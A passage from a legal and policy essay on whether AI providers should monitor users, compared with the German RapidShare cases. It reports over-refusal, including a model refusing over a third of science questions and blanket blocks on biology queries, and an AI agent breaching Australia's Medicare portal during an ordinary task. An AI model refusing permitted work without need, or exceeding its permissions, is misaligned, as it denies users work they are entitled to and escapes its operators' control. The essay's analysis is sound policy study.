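| Keyword filter | Lawful files contain the same words | A classifier that scores the whole exchange | Where lawful and unlawful users write the same thing |
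| Blocking .rar files | Far too many of them are lawful | Blocking a whole subject, such as biology | Yes |
| Deleting every match automatically | Lawful files would go too | Automatic refusals and bans | More for bans than for refusals |
| Checks by staff | Too much work | Staff read what software ranks highest | Mainly for appeals |
| Blocking IP addresses | Many people share one | Restricting accounts | Where many people share an account |
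| Removing links from other sites | RapidShare did not run those sites | Recalling an output that a user has copied elsewhere | Yes |

A classifier avoids a keyword filter's most obvious mistakes because it takes the surrounding words into account. For example, it can distinguish a question about killing a frozen computer program from one about killing a person.

Screening doesn't help when a lawful and an unlawful user would write the same thing, which is common in security work. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited (such as writing ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign (such as debugging). "Dual use" means work that could serve attackers or defenders. Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, counts as high-risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the lawful and harmful cases differ only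 in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. For now, it aims to block both. The Düsseldorf court had the same difficulty with private copies of films, which could be identical to pirated ones.

OpenAI reports that, under ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a security flaw is real. It completed 92% for users in OpenAI's vetted programme. Security testers outside the programme can therefore hardly use the service for this task.

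Scientists have a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, reports two scores for Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions in tests run by the company Vals AI. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so it must have refused more than a third of the questions. The article also notes that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a court that looked only at the overall index would conclude that the safeguards burden almost nobody.

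Averages can also hide errors in less-used languages, where developers have less text to train and test classifiers on. If a language accounts for 0.1% of traffic and a classifier wrongly refuses 5% of it, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.005 percentage points. The provider won't notice unless it tests that language separately.

Fiction is easier to handle than a question from a toxicologist, who needs the correct dose. A classifier can recognise a story about a poisoning but can't verify that a novelist is writing it. But a murder scene seldom needs a correct dose, so a model can protect the public by leaving it out and still give the writer a usable scene.

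A crude keyword filter for "insomnia" would have caught a sleep researcher's data by accident, but many wrongful refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. In September it again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking, although it reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. A safety margin can be proportionate, but the provider should be able to justify its chosen width with figures like SecureBio's.

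Anthropic's blocking of biology queries on Fable 5 is the closest parallel to blocking every .rar file. At launch, it blocked almost all of them, knowing that most of the people affected were harmless. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and in its tests biology questions were switched to the weaker model about 85% less often. So Anthropic later considered most of the questions it had blocked safe to answer. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

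This broad block on biology questions is still easier to defend than the .rar block. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months, and people with biology questions still got an answer. The weaker answers meant a moderate loss of quality. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* covers another test, in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may have been harder. A law that required such a broad block permanently, even after a narrower classifier became available, would fail the necessity step.

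### Staff, accounts and appeals

No company could have its staff read everything people send to a chatbot, but software can now select which conversations they read. Zhang and colleagues found that Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This comparison doesn't count misuse that both missed. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to add a few words. Since June 2026, it has also detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

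At a false-positive rate of 1%, 100 million harmless conversations produce a million false flags. Reading them all at two minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours. If software ranked them and staff read only the most urgent hundredth, it would take about 330 hours. Ranking therefore greatly weakens the objection about workload, especially to Atari's narrower request for manual checks of suspicious files only. It does not protect the privacy of the people whose conversations staff read.

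Appeals are harder to reduce, because everyone who appeals needs an answer. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take about 66,000 hours, roughly six months' work for 80 people. A user with a lawful purpose may do better to apply for vetted access before being blocked. OpenAI admits individuals to its security programme if they verify their identity, but its biology programme is for organisations, so an independent biologist has no equivalent route.

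An account identifies a user better than a shared IP address does, because it usually belongs to one customer, and paying customers also leave payment details. Restricting an account affects the person who caused the problem, though that person may later open another.

The old difficulty arises again when a business builds an app on a provider's programming interface, because thousands of people may use the model through one account. Suspending that account would punish all of them for one person's misuse. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests so that it can act against that person alone. A duty to ban misusers would be much easier to justify if the law also required providers to offer this option.

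Accounts don't give a provider all the information it might need, either. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Whether blocking is pointless if another model will answer

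The Düsseldorf court reportedly also called some measures pointless, which is an objection to their suitability. For AI, the strongest argument of this kind is that a blocked user can download a model and run it without screening, or try another company's service.

Whether that defeats the purpose depends on the task. The export controls of June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Kimi is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier models in the series.

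Anthropic had an interest in showing that the report was minor, since its two best models were offline. But if the comparison is right, blocking these requests on Fable 5 protects almost nobody. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. As a response to this report, the classifier comes close to what the Düsseldorf court meant by pointless.

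The evidence for biology points the other way. Anthropic concluded from its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else, which would include every downloadable model. Hacking ability can also rise quickly from one hosted model to the next. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If the best downloadable model were only as good as Sol, an attacker limited to it would solve fewer than half as many challenges as one using Astra.

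A small gap in reliability between hosted and downloadable models matters more when a project has many steps. OpenAI expects someone developing a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help rather than one answer. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a hosted model gets each step right 95% of the time while a downloadable one manages 80%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is about 60% with the hosted model and 11% with the downloadable one. For the same reason, screening can stop a project even if it misses most of the project's requests.

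The advantage is temporary, because downloadable models improve too. Suppose a block keeps a capability from attackers for six months, and free access would lead to one attack every ten years on average. The block prevents an expected 0.05 attacks, or $500 million of damage if each attack does $10 billion. This assumes that the attackers give up or are caught in the meantime. If they wait, the delay helps only if others use the time, for instance to repair vulnerable software. Six months is useful for such repairs but may be too short to develop a vaccine.

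A monitoring duty should therefore concern what a service adds to the tools people already have. Anthropic applies this principle in part of its screening, where it aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could be tricked into finding Log4Shell just before then would have been a grave risk, but the same trick would not help an attacker today because every scanner detects the flaw. If nobody updated a list of prohibited help, its outdated entries would burden security workers without protecting anyone.

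### What the burden means for a small provider

Running a good screen can take very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model from Google needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Building and testing the screen is expensive. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the 2026 classifiers, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. OpenAI used 200,000 hours of graphics processor time on one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. It also has to train its internal classifiers separately for each model. If safeguards cost $1 million to develop, the cost per user is a tenth of a cent for a service with a billion users, but $100 for one with 10,000.

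A small company that builds an app on a large provider's model benefits from that provider's screening, but one that runs a published model on its own servers has to arrange screening itself. It can use a ready-made checker such as gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that resembles the safety reasoner around GPT-6 Astra. The company still has to run the checker, test how often it is wrong on its users' requests, and handle complaints.

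A burdensome monitoring duty on such a company would often do little to stop people from getting help with weapons or hacking, because a capable attacker could download the same model. The Düsseldorf objections are strongest here, since the measure costs a lot per user and is easy to avoid.

The danger of sexualised pictures of real people lies mainly in how easy a service is to use, since someone who would misuse a website with one button may never install a model at home. A small image-editing site can therefore do serious harm, and a duty to check its edits can be proportionate even if it costs much more per user than at a large company. Under German law after the RapidShare rulings, the site could argue that a particular check was technically or economically unreasonable. But the Bundesgerichtshof did not accept RapidShare's unsupported warning that filtering threatened its existence,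 so a small AI provider would need to show what the check costs and how many lawful customers it would lose.

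## How a generated output differs from a stored file

RapidShare's users uploaded films and games that already existed, and the courts disagreed about how hard the company should look for them. An AI service usually makes the objectionable text or picture itself, at a user's request. This difference makes a monitoring duty easier to justify in some ways than it was for RapidShare, but in other ways harder to carry out or less useful.

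### The provider's model composes the content

If a user gives ChatGPT only the title of a song and asks for the lyrics, the rest of the answer comes from a model that OpenAI built and trained. OpenAI therefore can't easily call the lyrics somebody else's information, as RapidShare could truthfully call a pirated film, so it is reasonable to expect more of an AI provider than of a host.

The user's contribution varies, though. Someone who pastes in a libellous letter and asks for a translation has supplied nearly all the content. A sexualised edit of a photograph falls between the song and the letter, because the user chose the victim and supplied the picture while the model drew the altered body. A rule that treats all outputs as the provider's own, or all as the user's, will be wrong in many cases.

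### Each output is new, and the provider can stop it in advance

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The output of music generators varies in the same way. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, records in its judgment on the music generator Suno that staff and lawyers of the rights society GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times to get versions of the hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht".

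Exact hash matching can't catch generated outputs that vary, because each version has a different hash. Deletion also achieves little, since the provider can remove a chat from one user's history after a complaint, but the model may still give the same answer to the next person. RapidShare had to delete the reported file and prevent further copies, whereas an AI service's task is almost entirely prevention.

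The difficulty of preventing an output depends on its content. Lyrics stay recognisable, so software can compare the model's text with a list of protected songs as the model writes. A false claim about a person can be worded in hundreds of ways, so a filter has to recognise its meaning. For help with weapons, the provider can list some known dangerous methods but otherwise has only a description of a category. The EU Court of Justice has mostly accepted monitoring duties with a target defined in advance. The novelty of each output is therefore a greater obstacle to a duty covering weapons or fraud than to one covering named songs.

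An AI provider can also act before any harm occurs. A chatbot's refusal only denies most users an answer they never had, whereas RapidShare's filter could deprive people of files they owned. This makes a duty to prevent harm easier to accept in the AI provider's case.

A mistaken refusal is harder to identify than a mistaken deletion. The owner of a deleted backup could show what the file had contained, but when a model declines to answer, a reviewer has only the prompt and must guess whether the answer would have been harmful. The provider could keep the text it withheld so that reviewers could check it, but it would then be storing more about its users.

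### Usually only one person sees it

A private chat has no public link, so the victim of a fraudulent letter written with a chatbot's help can't send the provider a notice. A duty that begins only with a notice, as RapidShare's did, would rarely begin for this kind of harm.

For other harms, outsiders can find the problem more easily than they could on RapidShare, because anyone can ask a chatbot about a song or about themselves, whereas rights holders could not search RapidShare's servers. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that GEMA discovered its members' lyrics by sampling ChatGPT. Notices can therefore work where an ordinary question produces the same content for anyone who asks, but they fail where the output depends on something only the user has, such as a private photograph or a plan.

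A single recipient also limits some harms. A false accusation does less damage when one person reads it than when it appears on a social network. Instructions for a weapon are different because one capable reader may be enough to cause the harm. The private setting therefore weakens the case for screening chats for defamation, as it does for copyright, but strengthens the case for checking them without waiting for a notice where a single answer could cause great harm.

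Users make some outputs available to others. Suno users can publish songs on its public music service, while an unpublished song can be reached only through its direct address, much like an unshared file on RapidShare. ChatGPT users can create a link that lets anyone who has it open a conversation. Once a user publishes a song or creates such a link, rights holders and victims have something to find and report.

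### The provider processes every prompt anyway

Unlike RapidShare, an AI provider can't serve its users without processing what they send. An automatic check therefore adds little to the provider's costs. It is also only slightly more intrusive if it affects nothing but the answer and leaves no record.

Users have not given up their privacy just because the provider processes their prompts. A word processor handles every word of a letter without evaluating the writer. Processing a question about poisons in order to answer it is different from scoring the person who asked, keeping the score and showing the conversation to an employee. The provider's existing access to prompts is therefore a much stronger argument for automatic refusals than for records or reports.

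### Agents can act on other people's systems

A stored film does nothing until somebody downloads it, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can log in to websites, run programs and change data. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

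If a user tells an agent to break into a portal, the provider may be able to spot the danger by reading the prompt. If the agent breaks in while pursuing an ordinary task, the prompt looks harmless, and screening of users will not detect the break-in. The provider would have to monitor the agent instead, record which systems it contacts and which passwords it uses, and stop it when it exceeds its permissions.

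The Düsseldorf court's objection to general suspicion does not apply to that kind of supervision, because a company that checks its own software is not accusing its customers. The share of users who are lawful does not matter here. Some privacy problems remain, because an agent that handles someone's email will leave traces of that email in its log. But a duty to log an agent's outgoing actions can be much narrower than a duty to read everything its users write. The duty can also include promptly notifying the owner of an affected system, which would have mattered in Australia.

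### *GEMA v OpenAI*

Courts have begun to decide whose content an output is. In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, which had also been RapidShare's opponent in Hamburg, in a dispute with OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the chorus of a song was, using two versions of the model without web search. Some answers mixed correct lines with invented ones. The judges relied on a 25-word chorus for one song and a 15-word passage for another.

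LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) held that OpenAI itself had made the song lyrics available to the public. OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, which memorised the lyrics as a result. The court did not hold the user responsible, because the questions were open and did not dictate the content of the answers. It also did not matter that each answer went to one person, since anyone with an internet connection could get the lyrics at any time.

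OpenAI asked for the allowances that courts have made for search engines and platforms. The judges refused to compare it with a hosting platform, which only provides infrastructure for what other people do. They reasoned that duties of care for intermediaries exist to extend liability to those who contribute only indirectly to a violation. A company that commits the violation directly is liable regardless of these duties and can't use them as a defence.

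RapidShare had to answer for users' violations only if it had neglected a reasonable check, so the case depended on what filters could do and what they cost. The order against OpenAI did not depend on a neglected check or on a prior letter about a particular song. If that reasoning stands, much of the RapidShare argument about proportionality is irrelevant to whether a provider is liable for what its model generates.

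The difference between a generated output and a stored file can affect what a provider must do after a ruling against it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and outputs or face a penalty of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. Yet the judgment records that researchers have found no complete way to stop memorised text from appearing across all kinds of input. No filter can guarantee compliance, so a court considering a penalty will have to decide whether OpenAI was at fault, which depends on how much checking is reasonable.

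For the copies on users' screens and in their chat histories, the judges applied the German rules on perpetrators and asked who controlled the act. They decided that OpenAI did, but added that a provider could lose this control to a user who provokes the output. They did not say exactly what counts as provoking, but it more likely covers a user who works to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions than one who just asks for a chorus.

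Because of this exception, the Munich judgment gives less support than it first seems to for monitoring users on the ground that the provider is the author of the output. The provider's responsibility is clearest when ordinary questions produce harmful content, and it can find many such faults by testing the model, without monitoring anyone. Monitoring is most useful against people who deliberately work around the safeguards, but those users contribute more to the output, which makes the provider closer to an intermediary.

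The law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

The same chamber went further in the Suno case on 31 July 2026. GEMA's side had entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. The judges considered these prompts open-ended and attributed the music to Suno. They made this point while applying US law to the way Suno had trained its model, so it is not a ruling on German hosting law. Repeating a prompt up to 176 times did not count as steering the result, because the prompt never changed.

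GEMA selected the results that showed the violation most strikingly, though it maintained that the others were infringing too. The selected results are fair evidence of who composed the music, but we can infer little from them about how common the problem is. One clear copy may be enough to establish liability, but a court deciding how broad a filter should be also needs to know how often ordinary users get such a copy.

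### The Hamburg order on Grok and the question before the EU Court

In September 2025 Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok. Grok had written on X that Campact, a German campaign organisation, received taxpayers' money, although Campact relies on donations. The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through Grok's account.

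This reasoning is narrower than the Munich court's because it rests on public posts under an account that belongs to the company. It doesn't settle who is responsible for the same sentence in a private chat. The injunction is also provisional, so it is weaker authority than a full judgment. As a monitoring duty, however, the order is modest because the statement is known and a court has already assessed it, as with the insult that Facebook had to remove in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. Monitoring is still difficult in practice because Grok may express the same claim in new words each time.

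The EU Court of Justice received a related question in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), where a Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the provider reproduces a press article when a user's prompt refers to the article and the chatbot's answer displays part of it. The case was still pending when the Munich court ruled for GEMA. Meese explains that the Munich judges saw no need to refer questions of their own because they thought the existing case law was clear enough.

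The Hungarian question matters for monitoring because a user who refers to a specific article in a prompt contributes more to the output than one who asks an open question. If such a prompt made the user responsible, the provider could argue more strongly that it is an intermediary. If the provider is responsible even for outputs from such prompts, only fairly unusual prompts would shift responsibility to the user.

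### Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A chatbot company that helps to create an answer seems to meet this definition, in which case the answer doesn't come from "another" provider and Section 230 wouldn't protect the company.

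The opposing argument is that a model recombines other people's writing at a user's request. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from websites, and an AI summary of several pages is similar. The argument is strongest for an answer that closely follows its sources and weakest for an accusation that appears in none of them. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied protection to a website that had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, as a model surely does when it invents the damaging part of a sentence.

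Two early chatbot cases left the issue open. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The same month, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot company, which had not relied on Section 230 at that stage.

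Losing Section 230 protection would give a company a reason to monitor users, because it could face damages, but would not in itself require monitoring. Compulsory searches would still raise a Fourth Amendment problem, since a user's messages don't become the company's when its model writes the replies.

### ChatGPT as a very large online search engine

The European Commission had to classify ChatGPT before these disputes ended. When it designated the service on 31 August 2026, it relied on OpenAI's own published figure of 159.1 million users for the six months to March 2026, as Search Engine Journal notes. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU for the six months to 30 September, more than four times the threshold.

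The European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". On the same day, according to its press release, the Commission classified Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users can spread third-party content to the public. A Commission source quoted earlier in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot like Grok, which is built into a social network.

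OpenAI must now assess and reduce the systemic risks of the service, including illegal content and harm to minors. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the act as requiring measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Independent auditors will check its compliance every year. The Commission can investigate how the service works, together with Ireland's media regulator, and can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

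The European Commission gives the services four months from notification to comply with these duties, "i.e. by January 2027". MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November 2026, but that would be only three months after the designation.

It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should be covered but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the Digital Services Act for the European Parliament, has warned that emotional dependency and manipulative design could escape the Act's strictest obligations. OpenAI's statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, refers only to "ChatGPT search".

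The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI must also assess the search engine's "related systems", and they see a case for counting the chat function as one. The designation also does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. If the Commission adopts their reading, OpenAI's risk assessment would at least have to cover the conversation about the election.

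Under EU law, a platform is a kind of host and can claim a host's liability exemption. The Next Web argues that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have implied that a model's output is third-party material that OpenAI merely stores. OpenAI could have cited that classification in every later lawsuit, although a court would still have had to determine who provided the particular content.

The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service, so OpenAI can invoke the act's ban on general monitoring for ChatGPT's search function with some confidence. It is less certain to be exempt from liability for that function, because the exemptions cover services that transmit, temporarily store or host information, and the act doesn't place search engines in any of these categories.

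### Host, hybrid or author

Academics disagree about how to classify the whole service. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo concede that chatbots fit the intermediary categories badly, since the user supplies only the prompt. They would still apply the Digital Services Act, or rules modelled on it, with providers accepting duties to assess and reduce risks in return for a host's more favourable liability rules.

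Bassini and Palumbo's main practical argument concerns a gap in the EU's AI Act, whose rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models before anyone builds them into a product. A chatbot that encourages self-harm may need changes to the app as well, such as a warning or a way to interrupt the conversation. They also think it unwise to hold companies, especially small ones, strictly liable for the output of a black-box system.

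The bargain is hard to apply to AI providers. A host earns its exemption by not knowing about the content and by removing it after a notice, but an AI provider has shaped the content, and often no third party sees the output to report it. If the exemption covered private chats, providers might receive it without ever having to remove anything. The risk duties would have to replace the missing notices, and a provider might comply with them by screening every conversation. The bargain therefore limits monitoring only if it includes the ban on general monitoring.

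In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) classify ChatGPT by function, as both a search engine and a host. They cite an estimate that it searches the web for 46% of queries, and would extend the search engine label to answers from the model's memory because these serve the same purpose. They consider it a host for some material, including users' prompts, which OpenAI stores so that people can continue a conversation or return to it. They do not consider it a host for its outputs, because users do not provide them.

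Their clearest example of hosting is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with instructions and documents and can offer to everyone else. A user supplies it, it stays the same, and other people can find and report it. If someone published one with instructions for harassing a particular person, OpenAI could respond much as RapidShare had to respond to a reported film.

The case for treating stored prompts as hosted material is weaker, because most people who ask a question want an answer and may not care whether anyone keeps the question. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the conversation can't work without storage, so using the service amounts to asking for storage. That is plausible for a saved chat history but doubtful for a single request through a programming interface that the provider deletes after answering.

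In an earlier post for the London School of Economics, Vermeulen and Lemoine mention a more generous possibility, that users also "provide" the output because their prompts cause it. This may suit the translated letter, but it stretches the word too far for an open question, which the user asked because they did not have the information.

Other writers see the provider as closer to an author or a manufacturer. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam, told journalists that ChatGPT combines a search engine and a platform with something closer to a publisher of its own content. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now wants regulators to treat it as a product and examine its design. *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI*, a student thesis by Ershad Tavanadoost (2026), proposes a new legal category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries".

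Supporters of treating the provider as a manufacturer could make more of the fact that manufacturers test goods before selling them and do not usually monitor how customers use them. If ordinary questions make a model reproduce lyrics or encourage self-harm, the provider can often discover this by asking such questions itself. Where testing works as well as reading real conversations, a duty to read them fails the necessity step of the proportionality test. Testing works less well against people who keep inventing new ways around the safeguards, so the provider may need some information from actual use in those cases.

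No single label fits every part of a hosted AI service, so the most convincing approach is to classify each part by its function. This also makes the legal uncertainty easier to handle, because a court can ask who supplied the item in dispute.

### What a provider loses if it is not a host

A provider that is not a host or other intermediary can't rely on the ban on general monitoring in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act. It has to argue instead that the costs and errors of monitoring outweigh the benefits, and it may lose if the harm that monitoring would prevent is serious enough.

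Proportionality and fundamental rights bind the state in either case. None of the three rights that the EU Court of Justice weighed against the *Netlog* filter depends on the company being a host. Two of them, data protection and freedom of expression, belong to users, so a provider willing to read everything can't waive those rights for them.

The table applies the functional approach to different items.

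| Item | Who supplies it | Closest comparison | Consequence for a monitoring duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved prompts and uploaded documents | The user | Stored files | The provider has a good argument that the ban applies. |
| Answer to an open question | The provider's model | A publisher's own text | The ban probably doesn't help, but proportionality does. |
| Web results in an answer | Other websites, summarised by the model | A search engine | The ban should apply, but the liability exemption is uncertain. |
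| Published custom GPT | The user | A post on a platform | The ban applies, and notices can work. |
| Agent's actions on other systems | The provider's software, on a user's task | A company's own machinery | The provider can supervise the agent without judging its users. |

Under this division, EU law might forbid a duty to read everyone's prompts but allow a duty to check every answer. Answers often repeat what the user wrote, so checking them would often reveal the same private information, such as someone's illness.

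Courts can limit the problem by looking at what the provider actually has to examine. Software can compare an answer with nine song lyrics and ignore the rest of the conversation, but it can't recognise help with fraud without knowing what the user wants. A duty to check answers for fraud is therefore in effect a duty to read prompts too. If the provider hosts those prompts, the state shouldn't be able to avoid the ban through the wording of the law.

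Even without a monitoring duty, a company that is liable for its model's output has an incentive to check it. If the company risks damages whenever an answer reproduces a protected song but loses little by refusing a lawful quotation, it will set its filter too strictly. A music critic who quotes two lines may then get a refusal. Legislatures that treat providers as authors should therefore also protect lawful answers, for example by requiring providers to offer a way to complain, as the EU did for upload filters.

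### Sites that store model files

Hugging Face and similar sites let people upload AI models for others to download. The site stores each file at the uploader's request and need not run it. The RapidShare reasoning applies here with few changes. The site is a host protected by the ban on general monitoring, but a notice about a particular file can require it to remove that file and look for further copies.

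The Munich judgment on OpenAI may give rights holders grounds for such a notice. The court held that a model which has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, even though the text exists only as numbers spread through it. On that view, GEMA could tell a site that a particular model file contains "Atemlos", just as the film distributor told RapidShare about *The Reader*.

Searching for further copies of a model by its fingerprint would have the same weakness as RapidShare's MD5 filter, because training the model slightly further or converting it to a smaller format changes the fingerprint. A search by name would miss renamed copies. To check other suspected copies, the site could run each model and ask for the chorus, as GEMA's lawyers did with ChatGPT. That is manageable for a few reported models but expensive for every upload.

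A duty to find every model that can produce abuse images or help with hacking would be much broader. File names do not reliably reveal these abilities, and a model that passes a test may gain them through a little further training after download. The site would have to test every upload for a category of danger and decide what counts. It could reasonably object that this is a general monitoring duty. A duty to block a model that its uploader advertises for undressing real people is far easier to defend.

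A site that hosts model files is also one of the last places where anyone can intervene, since nobody monitors a model once people run it on their own computers. Removing a model quickly is therefore useful even if copies survive elsewhere. Some sites, including Hugging Face, also run models for their visitors. A site that does this is providing a hosted AI service, and hosting the file does not settle who is responsible for what the model writes.

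## Private conversations and reports to the police

RapidShare's staff could check a keyword match by opening the file to see whether it was *The Reader*. An employee who checks a flagged chat may learn that the user is ill, in debt or afraid of a spouse. Lawful users therefore have more to lose when staff check their chats than when a filter scans file names, and more still if the company passes a conversation to the police.

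### What a chat reveals

Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, which is about 47 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. That figure understates how much private matter chats contain, because questions about a diagnosis, a divorce or a dispute with an employer mostly fall under other categories, such as practical guidance. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week.

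A file name is a few words chosen by the uploader, and a filter can compare it with a film title without processing any other information. But to decide whether "I could kill him" in a chat is a threat, a reviewer has to read the surrounding messages, which may describe a marriage, a medical history and children. Some of that information concerns people who never used the service, such as the user's husband.

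Doctors and lawyers have a duty to keep similar disclosures confidential, with exceptions that the law defines. A chatbot user relies on general privacy law and the company's policy, which the company can change.

### Whether people hold back

Monitoring can also harm people it never flags, if it deters them from asking questions. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) tested something close to this in *It's only a computer*. They had a virtual interviewer ask 239 people about their health and told some of them that a person was controlling it. Those who believed that only a computer was involved reported less fear of disclosing things and showed more sadness. The result suggests that a human reader inhibits people more than software does.

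Two other studies looked at behaviour outside the laboratory. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence agencies. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states with different rules on whether therapists must warn others about a violent patient, and estimated that mandatory warnings raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have told their therapists less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients.

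This evidence is suggestive at best for AI services. The experiment isolates the cause but covers only one interview, the Wikipedia readers were reacting to a government scandal, and states differ in many ways besides their rules for therapists. None of the three studies involved a modern chatbot.

There is also some evidence against a large effect. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that its staff might read threatening chats and refer them to the police, and ChatGPT still grew to more than a billion users. But the people whose silence would matter most, such as those frightened by their own violent thoughts, are too few to affect that total.

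### How long providers keep chats and who reads them

Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI removed deleted conversations within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. In May 2025, a US court ordered it to preserve deleted chats as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times, and the obligation lasted until September. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if users allowed it to train models on them, and for 30 days if they did not. It could keep conversations flagged as violations for two years and their safety scores for seven. Google kept Gemini chats that its reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

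A wrong flag can affect a lawful user even if the provider never acts on it. For example, a toxicologist whose questions repeatedly trigger a classifier may leave a much longer record than someone who asks for recipes.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes three stages of review. Software flags an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small number of cases get a deeper investigation. The staff also look at surrounding conversations and patterns over time, so one flag can expose far more than one message. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team could not keep up with the disturbing material, and that one reviewer used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. A duty to review more conversations would require more reviewers or leave less time for each case.

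Investigators can also obtain stored chats on request. OpenAI reports that in the second half of 2025 it received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. In the following half-year, it received 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are very small for a service of this size, and such requests come from investigators who already have a reason to ask.

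### Screening that exposes less

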